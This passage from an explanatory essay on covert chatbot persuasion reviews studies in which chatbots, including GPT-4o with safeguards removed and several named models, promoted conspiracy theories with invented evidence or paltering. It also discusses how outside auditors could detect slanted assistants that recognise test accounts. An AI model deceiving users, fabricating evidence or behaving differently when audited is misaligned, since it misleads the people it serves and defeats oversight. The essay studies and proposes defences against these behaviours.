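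Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the readings. Afterwards the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. But over all four conversations, participants' attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the readings, and there was no clear evidence that the disclosure changed this. One participant explained the difficulty: "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

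The study had so few participants that it could have missed an effect on attitudes, and the fixed timing of the disclosure makes the drop in ratings hard to interpret. Still, the participant pointed out a real gap in the notice. People who know that a chatbot can read their pulse still can't tell which sentences it phrased differently as a result. The researchers recommend an indicator that shows when a system is using such data, a way to turn the sensing off completely, and a log that outsiders can inspect.

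### Corrections afterwards

If nobody notices the influence in time, someone may still be able to undo it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a chatbot argue for or against it. The first of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People found the misleading chatbot no more biased than the accurate one, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one.

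The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and had another chatbot refute the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. The same thing happened in a second experiment with ordinary GPT-4o. One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their certainty rose to 99 per cent after the chatbot supported the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

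The correction worked much better than debriefing did for people who had used a biased writing tool. It answered particular claims, many of them false, whereas the writers had their own true reasons for what they had written. A persuasive chatbot also delivered the correction immediately, and the researchers measured belief right afterwards. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, so a warning that lowers trust in AI might make an AI's corrections less persuasive as well as its falsehoods.

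Corrections have also worked better than forewarning in direct comparisons. In *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on attitudes and intentions, with 657 and 427 people. Corrections reduced the misinformation's effects most when they came after it, and made no significant difference when they came before. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tagged headlines as true or false. A week later, people judged the headlines more accurately if the tags had appeared after they read each headline, rather than before or while they read it.

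That seems to contradict the research on the sleeper effect, which favoured telling people about an unreliable source in advance. But the notes in those experiments discredited an article without explaining what was wrong with it. A good correction gives people an explanation they can remember in place of the original claim. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that corrections reduce but don't eliminate false beliefs, and that they work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong.

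Attitudes are harder to repair than factual beliefs. In an article by VU Amsterdam, Dian van Huijstee describes a "lasting stain" that misinformation leaves even when people know it is false, especially when it is negative, like a false accusation. People have often drawn broader conclusions from the misinformation before it is corrected, and the correction doesn't automatically undo them.

A correction also requires someone who knows what the AI told each person. Costello and colleagues had every transcript and had designed the deception themselves. Usually only the user and the company see a private chat, whereas any reader can spot a false newspaper story and complain. If the company discovered that someone had tampered with its chatbot's instructions, it could search its records and contact the affected users. It is unlikely to do this if it wrote the deceptive instructions itself.

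### Protection that asks nothing of users

The last two experiments by Costello and colleagues tested whether the AI could provide the protection instead. In one, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued, so participants didn't have to notice, remember or resist anything. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by nearly two thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while it remained about as good at arguing against them (11.0 points, compared with 12.9 before).

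Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model, told to promote a theory truthfully, ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its usual effect by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice called paltering. A rule about truthfulness would therefore do little about the remark on basic income trials, which is accurate but incomplete. It would also have changed little in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where almost all the chatbot's claims were accurate.

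Some models apply such limits without a reminder. In the other experiment, the researchers told four models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of its conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. All four models have since been replaced, but the contrast shows that a developer can build a capable model that largely refuses to mislead people in this way. This protects users from a customer who misuses the model, but not from the developer, who can train the model differently.

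Outside audits could reveal what a developer has done. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers change. Their tests suggest this would be fairly easy. In response to 100 opening messages from real conversations, the assistant raised basic income 30 times when instructed to favour it and 23 times when instructed to oppose it. By comparison, the ordinary assistant argued against the views of fewer than one in a hundred of its users over eight weeks.

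An auditor has an easier task than a user or a warden, who must decide whether a single reply is manipulative, because an auditor can compare many conversations. Each remark about basic income might look innocent, but an auditor would notice if such remarks appeared in 30 of 100 conversations after appearing in almost none before. The auditor wouldn't need to recognise a technique or read a hidden plan.

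Auditors would need test accounts with different histories and opinions. Velez and colleagues' assistant argued against basic income with people who supported it and for it with people who opposed it. An auditor who used only new accounts might see neither slant, and one who averaged over all users might find that the two slants partly cancelled out. Auditors would also have to keep the company from recognising their accounts. Volkswagen passed emissions tests for years with software that detected when a car was being tested.

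The same method would work for a writing tool. The woman sees only one completion, but an auditor could enter "What people in my position need is" a thousand times, in letters about different jobs, and count how many completions mention a guaranteed income and how many mention employer-paid retraining. The auditor could then compare the counts with those from an earlier version of the tool or from a competitor's, without deciding what a neutral tool would suggest.
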